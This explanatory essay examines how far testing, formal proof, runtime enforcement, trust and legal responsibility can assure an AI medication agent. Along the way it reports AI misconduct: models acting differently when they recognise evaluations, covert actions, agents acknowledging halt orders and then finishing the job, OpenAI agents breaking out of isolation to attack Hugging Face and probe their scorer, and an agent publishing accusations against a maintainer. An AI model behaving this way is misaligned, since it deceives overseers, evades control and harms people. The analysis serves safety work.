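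Fixing faults as testing reveals them doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system and estimated its average time to the next failure as the developers removed faults. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures. A hospital that receives a new model from its vendor is in a similar position, because the old model's clean record is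 weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate such extreme reliability in complex software. Their arithmetic also applies to language models, but a medication agent may not need to be as reliable as an airliner's software. They mention robotic surgery, where the human work that a robot replaces already fails fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The hospital could compare the agent's breach rate with how often tired doctors change doses without the required approval, which probably happens often enough to measure.

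### Tests have to resemble use

The rule of three applies only to charts like those in the test. Suppose the agent never breaks its rule on routine orders but does so in 10% of cases where no pharmacist answers, and these cases make up 15% of real orders. Its overall breach rate is 1.5%. If all 300 test charts were routine, the test would find no breaches, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 1%.

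Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. Engineers can assume that a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, but a program that handles two similar inputs correctly can still fail on one in between. The medication agent, for example, might fail when a doctor words a note differently.

The runs also need to be independent. If the hospital gets its 300 runs by testing the agent ten times on each of 30 charts, and the agent nearly always does the same thing with the same chart, the hospital learns little more than it would from 30 runs. The bound would then be closer to 10% than to 1%.

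A language model may recognise that it is probably being tested, a difficulty called evaluation awareness that Littlewood and Strigini did not have to consider. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Its breach rate in testing is then 0.1%, and it has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 charts without a breach. Running more tests helps only if some go unrecognised. If the agent recognised them all, even three million runs without a breach would provide no evidence about its conduct on the ward.

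OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported a case of this in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written policy against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

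The percentages for o3 describe a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, but the staged blackmail scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same problem in a newer model. Evaluation awareness could also be more common than measured, because OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra's reasoning about grading only when the model writes it down.

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, because recognising a test would usually make a model behave better. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. It could not be sure how the model would behave in use, but even if the model had recognised the tests, OpenAI had little reason to expect it to behave better in use.

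The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by running the agent on live charts while the software records its tool calls without carrying them out. The agent then receives the same input as in real use until its first edit is blocked. After that, the chart is missing a change the agent would expect to see, so this method works best for the first decision in each case.

### Proving what a program will choose

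Testing samples a system's behaviour, while a proof can cover every case within its assumptions. The most relevant proofs concern *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, an older type of AI program that people write by hand. A BDI agent stores its beliefs about the world, its long-term goals (the desires) and the goals it is pursuing now (the intentions) as separate data. Its plans are rules of the form "when this happens, and you believe that, do the following". An engineer can look up a BDI agent's intentions directly, whereas finding an intention in a language model requires interpreting its activations.

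In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) define an agent as intending something if it has that thing as a goal and has selected a plan that can achieve it. They check such agents with a *model checker*, software that searches every possible run of a program for one that violates a stated property.

One of their examples is a robot that searches a small grid for a survivor after an earthquake. At each step its sensors may or may not report a human, and the model checker tries every combination of reports. It proved this property:

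□ (B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The box means "at every moment" and *B* means "the robot believes". So whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. For a second robot, which lifts rubble, they proved that if it believes there is a human at some position, it will eventually either intend to free the human or believe that the human is free.

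Neither result guarantees a rescue. Proving that the search robot will find the survivor requires assuming that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays still. If the survivor can move, the proof fails, because the survivor and the robot might never be in the same square at the same time. The method is useful in that it makes people write such assumptions down.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied the approach to ethics by proving that an agent chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. In the method described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. People supply a policy that ranks the violations, and the agent picks the plan that ranks best. The proof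 shows that if the agent chooses a plan that violates a principle, every other available plan was worse.

For the patient with failing kidneys, the plans might be to leave the dose alone, change it without approval, or wake the doctor. If waking the doctor is on the list of plans and the hospital ranks disturbing a doctor as the least serious violation, the agent will provably wake the doctor. But the agent will provably follow the hospital's ranking even if it is wrong. The proof shows that the agent obeys a policy, so the proof's moral value depends on the people who wrote the policy.

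### Why the proof does not transfer to a neural network

A language model has no list of intentions for a model checker to examine. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and nobody has identified a set of them that represents the intention to "wait for the pharmacist". A probe or the Jacobian lens may find related activity, but a statistical reading is a weak basis for a proof.

The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. The search robot either saw a human or didn't, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive 10^5000 different inputs of just 1,000 pieces. Researchers have proved some properties of much smaller networks, for example that slight changes to an image cannot alter the label a network gives it. Those properties are easy to state numerically, but to prove a property such as "never increases a patient's daily dose without approval", researchers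 would first have to define what counts as an increase, in every form a request could take.

Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the decision to a different component. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components, such as BDI agents, make an autonomous system's high-level decisions, so that people can verify them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still chooses a BDI agent for this reason, and notes that the model checker examines the same code the agent will run. In the hospital, a language model could read the chart and pass a few facts to a BDI agent, which would decide whether to edit the order.

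The weak point would be the facts that the language model supplies to the BDI agent. If the model outputs "dose unchanged" when the interval between doses has halved, the agent will make a provably correct decision based on false information.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, criticises layered systems by imagining an agent with a small component that can output only "good" or "bad" to indicate what kind of action the agent will choose. The developers build the component so that it always outputs "good", which is easy to prove. The agent then has provably good intentions, but its actions depend entirely on the rest of the system. Real BDI agents are much better than this, but Jilk thinks they share the fault to some degree, because the proof covers the high-level logic and leaves out how the system interprets the world and carries out its decisions.

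He gives the example of a rule never to kill a human. A system needs a definition of killing, such as a list of methods and weapons, and no list will be complete. If the system gains by killing, it may find a method that isn't on the list. A medication agent with a target for cleared prescriptions could similarly change the daily dose in a way that its rules don't define as a change.

Jilk also argues that no general procedure can take any agent and any set of rules and always tell whether the agent will obey them. He derives this from Rice's theorem, a standard result about the limits of computation. The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents, and an agent that never outputs anything is easy to verify. For a language model with a fixed input length, the theorem matters little compared with the number of possible inputs. That number is finite, so someone could in principle check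 every input, but there are far too many to check in practice.

The people Jilk criticises would accept much of this. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover decisions, not external effects, and Fisher told a workshop that the method verifies "not what system does, but what it tries to do". They and Jilk disagree mainly about how much such a guarantee is worth. Jilk disputes certainty about *general* AI, but he grants that a limited approach can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. Prescribing in one hospital is fairly narrow, and a proof that the agent never knowingly breaks the rule would rule out one kind of failure. The hospital would still need to check that the agent's beliefs about the chart are true.

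### Asking and stopping

Jilk describes an alternative that leaves the agent's internals alone. A separate program receives the agent's inputs, past actions and proposed action, and allows the proposed action only if it follows the rules. People can verify this program once and keep using it when the agent changes. The hospital's signature check is a simple version of such a program.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) shows how much it matters whether software enforces an instruction or only presents it to the model. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were told to halt while checking a server, and none stopped in 40 trials. In the 20 trials where the instruction arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time and then finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials.

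Munirathinam then had the surrounding software end the run whenever the halt signal appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials, across six models, while asking the agent to stop worked only 23% of the time on the same task. These models are no longer current, so the 23% may be out of date, but the enforcement result shouldn't depend on the model, because the software ends the run whatever the model outputs. An engineer can confirm this by reading a short piece of code. That is a better reason for confidence than the trials, since by the rule of three, 120 trials without a failure support only a failure rate below 2.5%.

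### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Software can enforce only a rule that someone has written precisely. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events, and it can express the pharmacist rule in one line:

¬change W approve

The symbol ¬ means "not", and *W* stands for "weak until". The formula forbids any dose change until an approval occurs. Here are two action logs to check against it.

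| Step | Good log | Bad log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the chart | Agent reads the chart |
| 2 | Agent asks the pharmacist | Agent asks the pharmacist |
| 3 | Pharmacist approves | Agent changes the dose |
| 4 | Agent changes the dose | Pharmacist approves |

In the good log, steps 1 and 2 contain no dose change, so the rule still holds. The approval in step 3 satisfies it, so the change in step 4 is allowed. In the bad log, the change in step 3 comes before any approval, so it breaks the rule, and the later approval does not undo the breach. Both logs end with the same dose in the chart, so someone who looked only at the result would miss the breach.

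Unlike the weak "until" (*W*), the ordinary "until" (*U*) also requires the approval to happen eventually. If the pharmacist never answers and the agent leaves the dose alone, the agent has kept the rule with *W* but, through no fault of its own, broken the rule with *U*.

The one-line version still has a gap, because a single approval would permit every later change to any order. The hospital can close it by naming the order *x* and the new daily amount *d*:

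For every x and d: ¬change(x, d) W approve(x, d)

Now an approval to give a patient 20 mg a day doesn't permit 40 mg, or a change to another patient's order. Halving the interval between doses also counts as a change, because it doubles the daily amount *d*. Most of the difficulty Jilk describes is in choosing such definitions, which the hospital has to do itself because the logic doesn't supply them.

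Software can enforce this rule before any harm occurs. It adds the proposed action to the log so far and blocks the action if the resulting log would break the rule whatever happens next. This doesn't work for a rule such as "the agent will eventually tell the nurse about the potassium result", because the agent could still do so later. If the rule has a deadline, the software can detect a breach once the time has passed, but it can't get the missing message sent by blocking actions.

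### How agents behave under enforcement

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a system of this kind and tested it on seven language models. The tasks required models to call simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed order, with loops and branches. The tools had uninformative names such as "tool_a", so a model had to follow the procedure and could not guess it from the names. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings:

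- In the *baseline*, the software scored the finished run and did not intervene.
- With *block-and-warn*, it blocked a call that broke a rule and sent a warning. If the model immediately repeated exactly the same call, the software let it through.
- With *soft-block*, it blocked such calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

The compliance score is the share of rules that a run satisfied, with more important rules counting for more:

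compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

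Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Soft-block produced the lowest score for three of them, probably because a run that ends early leaves required steps undone. (Elkoussy and Perez's text gives the number as four, but their scores show three.)

Models scored below 1 even when software was enforcing the rules because many of the rules required a step to happen, and the software could judge those only at the end. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 10% of forbidden actions got through. For the pharmacist rule, the hospital would want a stricter setting than block-and-warn, since an agent could get an unsigned edit accepted by submitting it twice. The models rarely did this in the experiment, but even rare failures are unacceptable when a dose could be dangerous.

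Compliance and accuracy often did not match. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of questions correctly with a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered only 43% correctly but scored 0.874 for compliance. A hospital that measured only compliance or only accuracy would misjudge both models.

The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. Shin suggested that the say-do gap arises because training rewards what models write but not what they do. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with half the reward based on compliance, a quarter on the right answer and a quarter on how closely its tool calls matched a correct example. Its compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and its accuracy from 8% to 46% on kinds of procedure it had not seen in training. This is encouraging evidence that rewarding conduct can improve it, although the evidence comes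 from one small model and the other parts of the reward may have contributed.

All of this work used artificial tools, where blocking a call harms nobody. On a hospital ward, an agent might cancel an old order and then find the replacement blocked, leaving the patient without the drug. The software should therefore treat the cancellation and the replacement as one action, or alert a person when it blocks something. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that a high score does not measure whether the procedure was a good one.

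### Whether the nurse needs more

If a signature check blocks every unsigned edit to a hospital ward's medication charts, the charts will show perfect compliance whether the AI agent editing them has never tried to make an unsigned edit or tries every night. Compliance with a rule enforced from outside therefore shows nothing about the agent's own intent.

The hospital should read the log of blocked attempts, because it does distinguish the two agents and suggests what would happen if the check failed. Even an empty log is limited evidence, since the agent may have waited because its instructions mention the check, or because no case had yet given it a reason not to.

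For the pharmacist rule, the nurse probably needs only a check without gaps. But keeping the rule is not enough for the patient with failing kidneys when no pharmacist answers. The hospital can cover that case by having ordinary software page the doctor after ten minutes. In a situation that nobody thought to write a rule for, the nurse depends on the agent's judgment, and she can learn little about that judgment from its record behind the check.

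## Trust and responsibility in mission-critical use

When something happens that nobody planned for, the nurse has to act on the medication agent's judgment before she can check it. The same is true in other mission-critical uses, where a failure can kill people, disrupt essential services or defeat the purpose of the whole operation. Whether she should call her attitude to the agent "trust" matters because the answer affects what she asks for beforehand and whom she expects to take responsibility if the patient is harmed.

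### Whether trust is the right word

The European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines in 2019 that called for trustworthy AI, and it counted the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, rejects this. He compares three accounts of trust, which all require that a person have confidence in the other party, believe it competent for the task, and be vulnerable to what it does. They differ over motive:

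- On the *rational* account, which is the risk-assessment view, any motive will do.
- On the *affective* account, the person also expects goodwill.
- On the *normative* account, she expects the other party to do what it ought to do, out of commitment to their relationship.

Of the rational, affective and normative accounts of trust, only the last two leave room for betrayal. Ryan argues that AI systems have no emotions and can't be held responsible, so they can meet only the rational account, which he says describes reliance. He also thinks that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Supporters of risk-assessment views could reply that his definition excludes their kind of trust. But his worry about responsibility doesn't depend on that definition. A hospital that advertises a "trustworthy" medication agent may find it easier to blame the agent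 when something goes wrong.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) extend the argument in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*. On their account, trusting someone means expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons. Reliability is not enough, because a person can be reliably immoral. They argue that AI systems cannot act for moral reasons, but that people can still work with these systems if they know how reliable they are. Their main example is a tool that scores calls to an American child welfare service. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and otherwise a staff member decides. Staff have information the tool lacks, for instance that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other, and studies found that they did not over-rely on the tool.

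Dorsch and Deroy recommend showing staff a reliability score, such as the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of a system's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the medication agent flags 50 orders as dangerous, is right about 40 of them, and misses another 20 dangerous orders. Its precision is 0.8, its recall about 0.67, and its F1 score about 0.73. An agent with precision and recall swapped would get the same F1 score but miss only 12 of the 60 dangerous orders, so the nurse should ask for both figures. Calculating the score also requires cases with known answers. Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on such data, so it doesn't cover much of what worries the nurse.

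In *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, Donati argues that dealing with autonomous agents is morally more complex than relying on an object. She holds that trust in them is not simply misplaced, but that people cannot trust them as they trust each other. *Hybrid Trust Making Sense of Trustworthy AI* (2023) similarly proposes an attitude between trust and reliance. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of a network that includes people, not of the machine alone.

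These views fit some facts about the ward, where the AI system, unlike a ladder, answers questions and gives assurances that a nurse plans her shift around. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, considers two more arguments for the same side, although he ends up opposing talk of trust in AI. The first is that some people do experience trust in AI systems, but this is weak because people also trust swindlers. The second is that people trust other non-human things, such as animals and institutions. This is a better argument, but a dog can be attached to its handler, and an institution has members who can answer for it.

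A clinician who accepts Ryan's view would ask for the agent's error rates on patients like hers, and reserve her trust for the pharmacist and the people who built and tested the system. She would not tell a patient that he can trust the agent. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* agrees that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and warns that this could affect the relationship between patients and doctors. According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, trust in a doctor can reflect her fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. The agent cannot take over that duty, so the doctor keeps it even when she follows the agent's advice. A commander with Ryan's view would treat an autonomous system as equipment, specify where it may operate, and never close an inquiry with the finding that "the system decided."

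Donati's view is compatible with all these precautions. She presents her paper as groundwork, so we must partly infer its implications for clinicians. A hospital that accepted her view would probably also examine what the agent's statements lead people to expect. Even if the agent's error rate is low, it is a problem if nurses stop checking charts after reading "I will not change a dose". A commander might have the unit train with the system to see how soldiers react when it surprises them, which they could not learn from a manual.

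### What soldiers know about each other

The philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks offer a different reason why a good test record may not be enough. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish thin trust, which means knowing what something will do in familiar situations, from thick trust, which means knowing why someone acts. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in each other because battlefields change quickly and training cannot include every situation. A soldier who knows a comrade's values and dispositions can work out what he will probably do in a situation that neither has seen before.

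Roff and Danks discuss weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator, respond to changes in context, and make plans that go beyond the immediate goal. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar setting, which makes thin trust difficult. Thick trust is also difficult, because soldiers are unlikely to know why the weapon acts as it does, and it may have no beliefs or desires in the human sense. More autonomy can therefore reduce trust, at least in near-future weapons.

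In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order doesn't know how the robot will move or whom it will classify as hostile. Danks thinks people can trust a system in a surprising situation only if they understand what it prioritises. He also wants a person to look at the system and its surroundings and decide whether to let it start, because the system may be impossible to recall once it has started.

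Testing can reveal some priorities, such as whether the medication agent gives more weight to kidney results than to a senior doctor's preference, but it covers only the details that testers thought to change. We predict how people will act in untested situations from long experience of how human traits go together, and nobody knows how far such inferences hold for language models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rarely carried out unethical requests in English but often did so in Hindi, whereas we would expect a bilingual colleague to act similarly in both languages.

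Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build trust in an autonomous weapon, which could be combined. A specialist could handle the weapon, much as a dog handler works with a military dog. The whole unit could train with it, starting in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or the armed forces could change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone understands them and their uses. On a ward, the handler might be a pharmacist who works with the medication agent every day. What she had learned about its behavior could become misleading overnight if the vendor replaced the model.

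*What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British defence training resource, links such concerns to JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence. The directive requires qualified staff, systems whose workings operators can understand, and assessment throughout a system's life. These requirements would help with thin trust, and perhaps a little with thick trust.

Service members' reports of their own trust only partly match the theory. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that US service members' trust in AI partners rested on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight, none of which is a value or disposition of the machine. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as somewhat like parents to a developing machine teammate. They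 would feel responsible for its behaviour, and might not lose trust in it over unethical actions until they thought it had matured. Fourteen interviews can't establish how pilots would act in combat, but they suggest that people may extend a personal kind of trust to a machine without the knowledge that Roff and Danks think such trust requires.

### Command when there is no time to check

In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) studied military command for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They define trust in AI as having certain expectations of a system's behaviour without assuming any motive, so they mostly avoid the dispute between Ryan and Donati. They argue that commanders need to be able to trust the system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and the organisation around it. They consider the last of these the hardest and arguably the most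 critical.

Most missile defence systems can detect and destroy an incoming missile without human intervention, because a late response is usually more dangerous than an occasional accident. After a US Patriot system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet, the military put people back into part of the decision, but a Patriot later shot down another friendly aircraft. Someone who spends most of a shift watching a machine may not be ready to take over within seconds. Similarly, a pharmacist who has approved 200 correct edits in a row might miss an incorrect one.

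Balis and O'Neill conclude that armed forces have to change their training and command structures as well as add human control. Their study builds on a report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company that stands to gain if armed forces adopt more AI, so readers may want to discount its enthusiasm a little. They do acknowledge the difficulties openly. Armed forces rarely fight a real opponent, so they have few real cases for a system to learn from. A hospital handles thousands of orders a year and can much more easily find out whether its agent works.

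### Too much trust and too little

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less. Balis and O'Neill point out that under-trust can be just as risky. Suppose the medication agent recommends the right dose for 90 of 100 orders, and a pharmacist working alone would get 80 right.

| The pharmacist | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|
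| Accepts every recommendation | 10 |
| Overrides 30 at random | About 13 |
| Overrides 10 doubtful ones, including 6 of the agent's errors | About 6 |

In the second row, she lets through 7 of the agent's errors and adds about 6 of her own. In the third, she lets through 4 and adds about 2. Her *calibration*, which means relying on the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong, matters more than her average level of trust.

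An explanation should help a user judge when to rely on an AI agent, but it can simply make her rely on it more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations therefore seem to help users decide which answers to rely on mainly when they include something users can check.

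Bad AI advice can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group's average diagnostic score was about 73%, compared with about 85% for the group whose recommendations had no deliberate errors. The trial was small. It also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Shaw and Nave's experiments, which included a group without AI, suggest that bad advice is itself harmful.

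The wording of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. The medication agent might therefore do more good by warning that it can misread changes to the interval between doses than by promising never to change a dose. The warning helps only if the agent gives it more often when it is more likely to be wrong, since people will soon learn to ignore a warning on every order.

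Balis and O'Neill describe an explanation as a story about a decision, and add that even a compelling one "need not be true". They think rigorous testing may be enough to justify using some advanced systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. A list of the situations in which the agent has failed may be more useful to the nurse than a fluent explanation of why it is right this time.

### Two incidents

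In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It inferred this motive from records of what the agents wrote and did, which are limited evidence of motive.

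The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after the victim had gone public. OpenAI answered for the attack in the sense that it contained the agents and published the report. It later paused some training for two weeks, and in September US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company. The isolation was supposed to do the same job as the hospital's signature check, but it had a gap. A hospital whose vendor describes an agent as isolated should ask how the isolation was tested and who would notice if it failed.

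In a smaller incident, nobody publicly took responsibility for what an AI agent did. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a programming library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice. The person who ran the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. That may well be true, but someone chose to give the agent so little oversight.

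### The responsibility gap

The anonymous operator's excuse has a respectable philosophical relative. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning can come to behave in ways that its makers cannot predict and its operators cannot control.
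3. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Andreas Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines for whose actions nobody can fairly be held responsible, or accept this responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He held that fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He argued that blaming the programmers would be unfair because they cannot foresee what a truly autonomous weapon will choose, especially if they warned the army of its limits. Blaming the commanding officer would be unfair because the officer cannot foresee the weapon's choices either. The machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

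*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) describes the same gap in language models used in medicine and finance, and proposes that regulators classify systems by their complexity, autonomy and predictability. This classification could show where gaps are likely, but people would still have to fill them.

The most persuasive reply is that the first premise requires too much foresight. The hospital may not have foreseen that the medication agent would halve the interval between doses, but it could foresee that the agent might misunderstand "dose", and it chose to let the agent edit orders. People are routinely responsible for risks they take, even when they could not predict the exact result. Danks describes the same practice in Western armed forces, where the person who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible if it goes wrong. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason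 not to use weapons they don't trust. Sparrow would object that this can be unfair to the officer. It is unfair if superiors ordered him to use a weapon that they had tested badly, but in that case the superiors are responsible.

The reply is weaker when everyone was careful. If the vendor tested thoroughly, the hospital installed a check and the doctor read the chart, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a freak overdose. Drugs and surgery can also cause harm that is nobody's fault. The law can still decide who compensates the family, but a payment may not satisfy relatives who want someone to admit fault.

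### Inferring intent from conduct

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat some AI conduct as intentional and attribute it to people or companies. They point out that the law already relies on intent that nobody has observed. Courts infer it from behaviour, enforce contracts that people claim to have signed as a joke, and convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay separate an AI system's status (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (whose conduct its actions count as) and from governance (the arrangements for managing risk and paying for harm). A court can decide attribution without deciding whether the system is a legal person.

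They suggest five factors for deciding whether to treat conduct as intentional:

- *Autonomy and initiative*: how far the system went beyond what people told it to do. Halving an interval when its instructions were to clear overdue prescriptions would count.
- *Goal persistence*: whether it adapts to obstacles and keeps going, for example by trying another route after a blocked edit.
- *Inducement of reliance*: whether its designers built it to win trust, perhaps with reassuring sentences about pharmacists.
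- *Opacity*: whether anyone, including its designers, can reconstruct why it acted.
- *Deployment context*: whether the setting is high-risk or the users are vulnerable, which lowers the threshold.

Whether conduct counts as intentional can vary with the area of law, so conduct that counts in a claim for damages might not count in a criminal trial. As evidence for the second factor, Gervais and Nay report 50 trials in which an agent's task kept failing but the agent never drifted from its objective, even when it gave up.

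The first two factors resemble the evidence people use to infer each other's intentions, but the last two do not. A surgeon doesn't intend a death any more because nobody can explain her decision or because she works in a hospital. Gervais and Nay themselves state that the factors only justify attributing intent and do not establish that it is real. A court could therefore treat the medication agent's conduct as intentional under the five factors even though the agent never foresaw the result and so would not meet Ashton's definition. Negligence or strict liability (liability without fault) would lead to the same defendants, which raises the question of why the court should speak of intent at all. Gervais and Nay answer that if the law ignores AI behaviour, each person involved can use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

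They reject legal personhood for AI because it could shift blame away from the people who have real control, and because there is little point in convicting a system that nobody can punish or deter. They compare AI to dangerous animals, whose owners must pay for the harm they cause regardless of what the animal intended. AI systems are an easier case in one respect, since people design them and choose their objectives.

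The proposal is a white paper, and its five factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test, according to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq. The commentary also describes law that is consistent with the proposal. A California statute signed in October 2025 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the statute does not make them liable without fault. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

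The legal scholar Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, distinguishes cases in which a person used the system only as a tool, planned together with it, or started it and saw it go off course on its own. Ordinary law on defective products and warnings would still govern the first kind. A doctor who types an exact dose and gets a different one in the chart has a claim under that law, whereas one who spent an hour working out a treatment plan with the agent may share the responsibility.

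*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", for identifying AI agents and assigning liability. It addresses the objection that penalties can't work on something without fear or desire by arguing that agents are goal-oriented. They behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, the paper argues, whether or not they experience anything. But a penalty works only if it interferes with something the system pursues, and a fine on an A-corp may have as little effect on the medication agent as the vendor's bond.

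### Responsibility laundering

In the Truthdig article, a bioethicist who specialises in neurointensive care warns that legal personhood for AI would invite *responsibility laundering*, in which people escape blame by saying that the system did it. In medicine, a justified decision can still leave the clinician with a "moral residue", a lasting sense of responsibility, because no option satisfied every obligation. A machine cannot carry that sense of responsibility or repair the damage it did.

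The article proposes "authorized agency" instead, which has four parts. The *authority envelope* sets out what an agent may do, to whom and under what conditions. For the medication agent, "may edit orders" would be too vague, but "may prepare changes to the daily amount for a pharmacist to sign" would be acceptable. A *human-of-record*, whose name is public, authorises the envelope and answers for the agent even if it exceeds the envelope. That person has *interrupt authority*, the right to stop the agent without having to justify it or suffer for it at work. An *answerability chain* links each action to the person who authorised it.

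Under such a scheme, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact. But a hospital could misuse it by naming a junior pharmacist as the human-of-record for a system that she did not choose and cannot inspect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The right to stop the agent gives the pharmacist some protection if she can use it during a busy night shift. It would be better to name a senior person who can also refuse to buy the system or insist on more tests.

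### What institutions use in place of a machine's word

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Health service standards in England have also required manufacturers of clinical software and the organisations that install it to prepare one. For the medication agent, the main claim might be that no patient's daily dose changes without a pharmacist's approval. The evidence would include the log of blocked attempts and tests of the signature check. The hospital would also have to show that a blocked edit cannot leave a patient without a drug, and that someone gets a page when no pharmacist answers.

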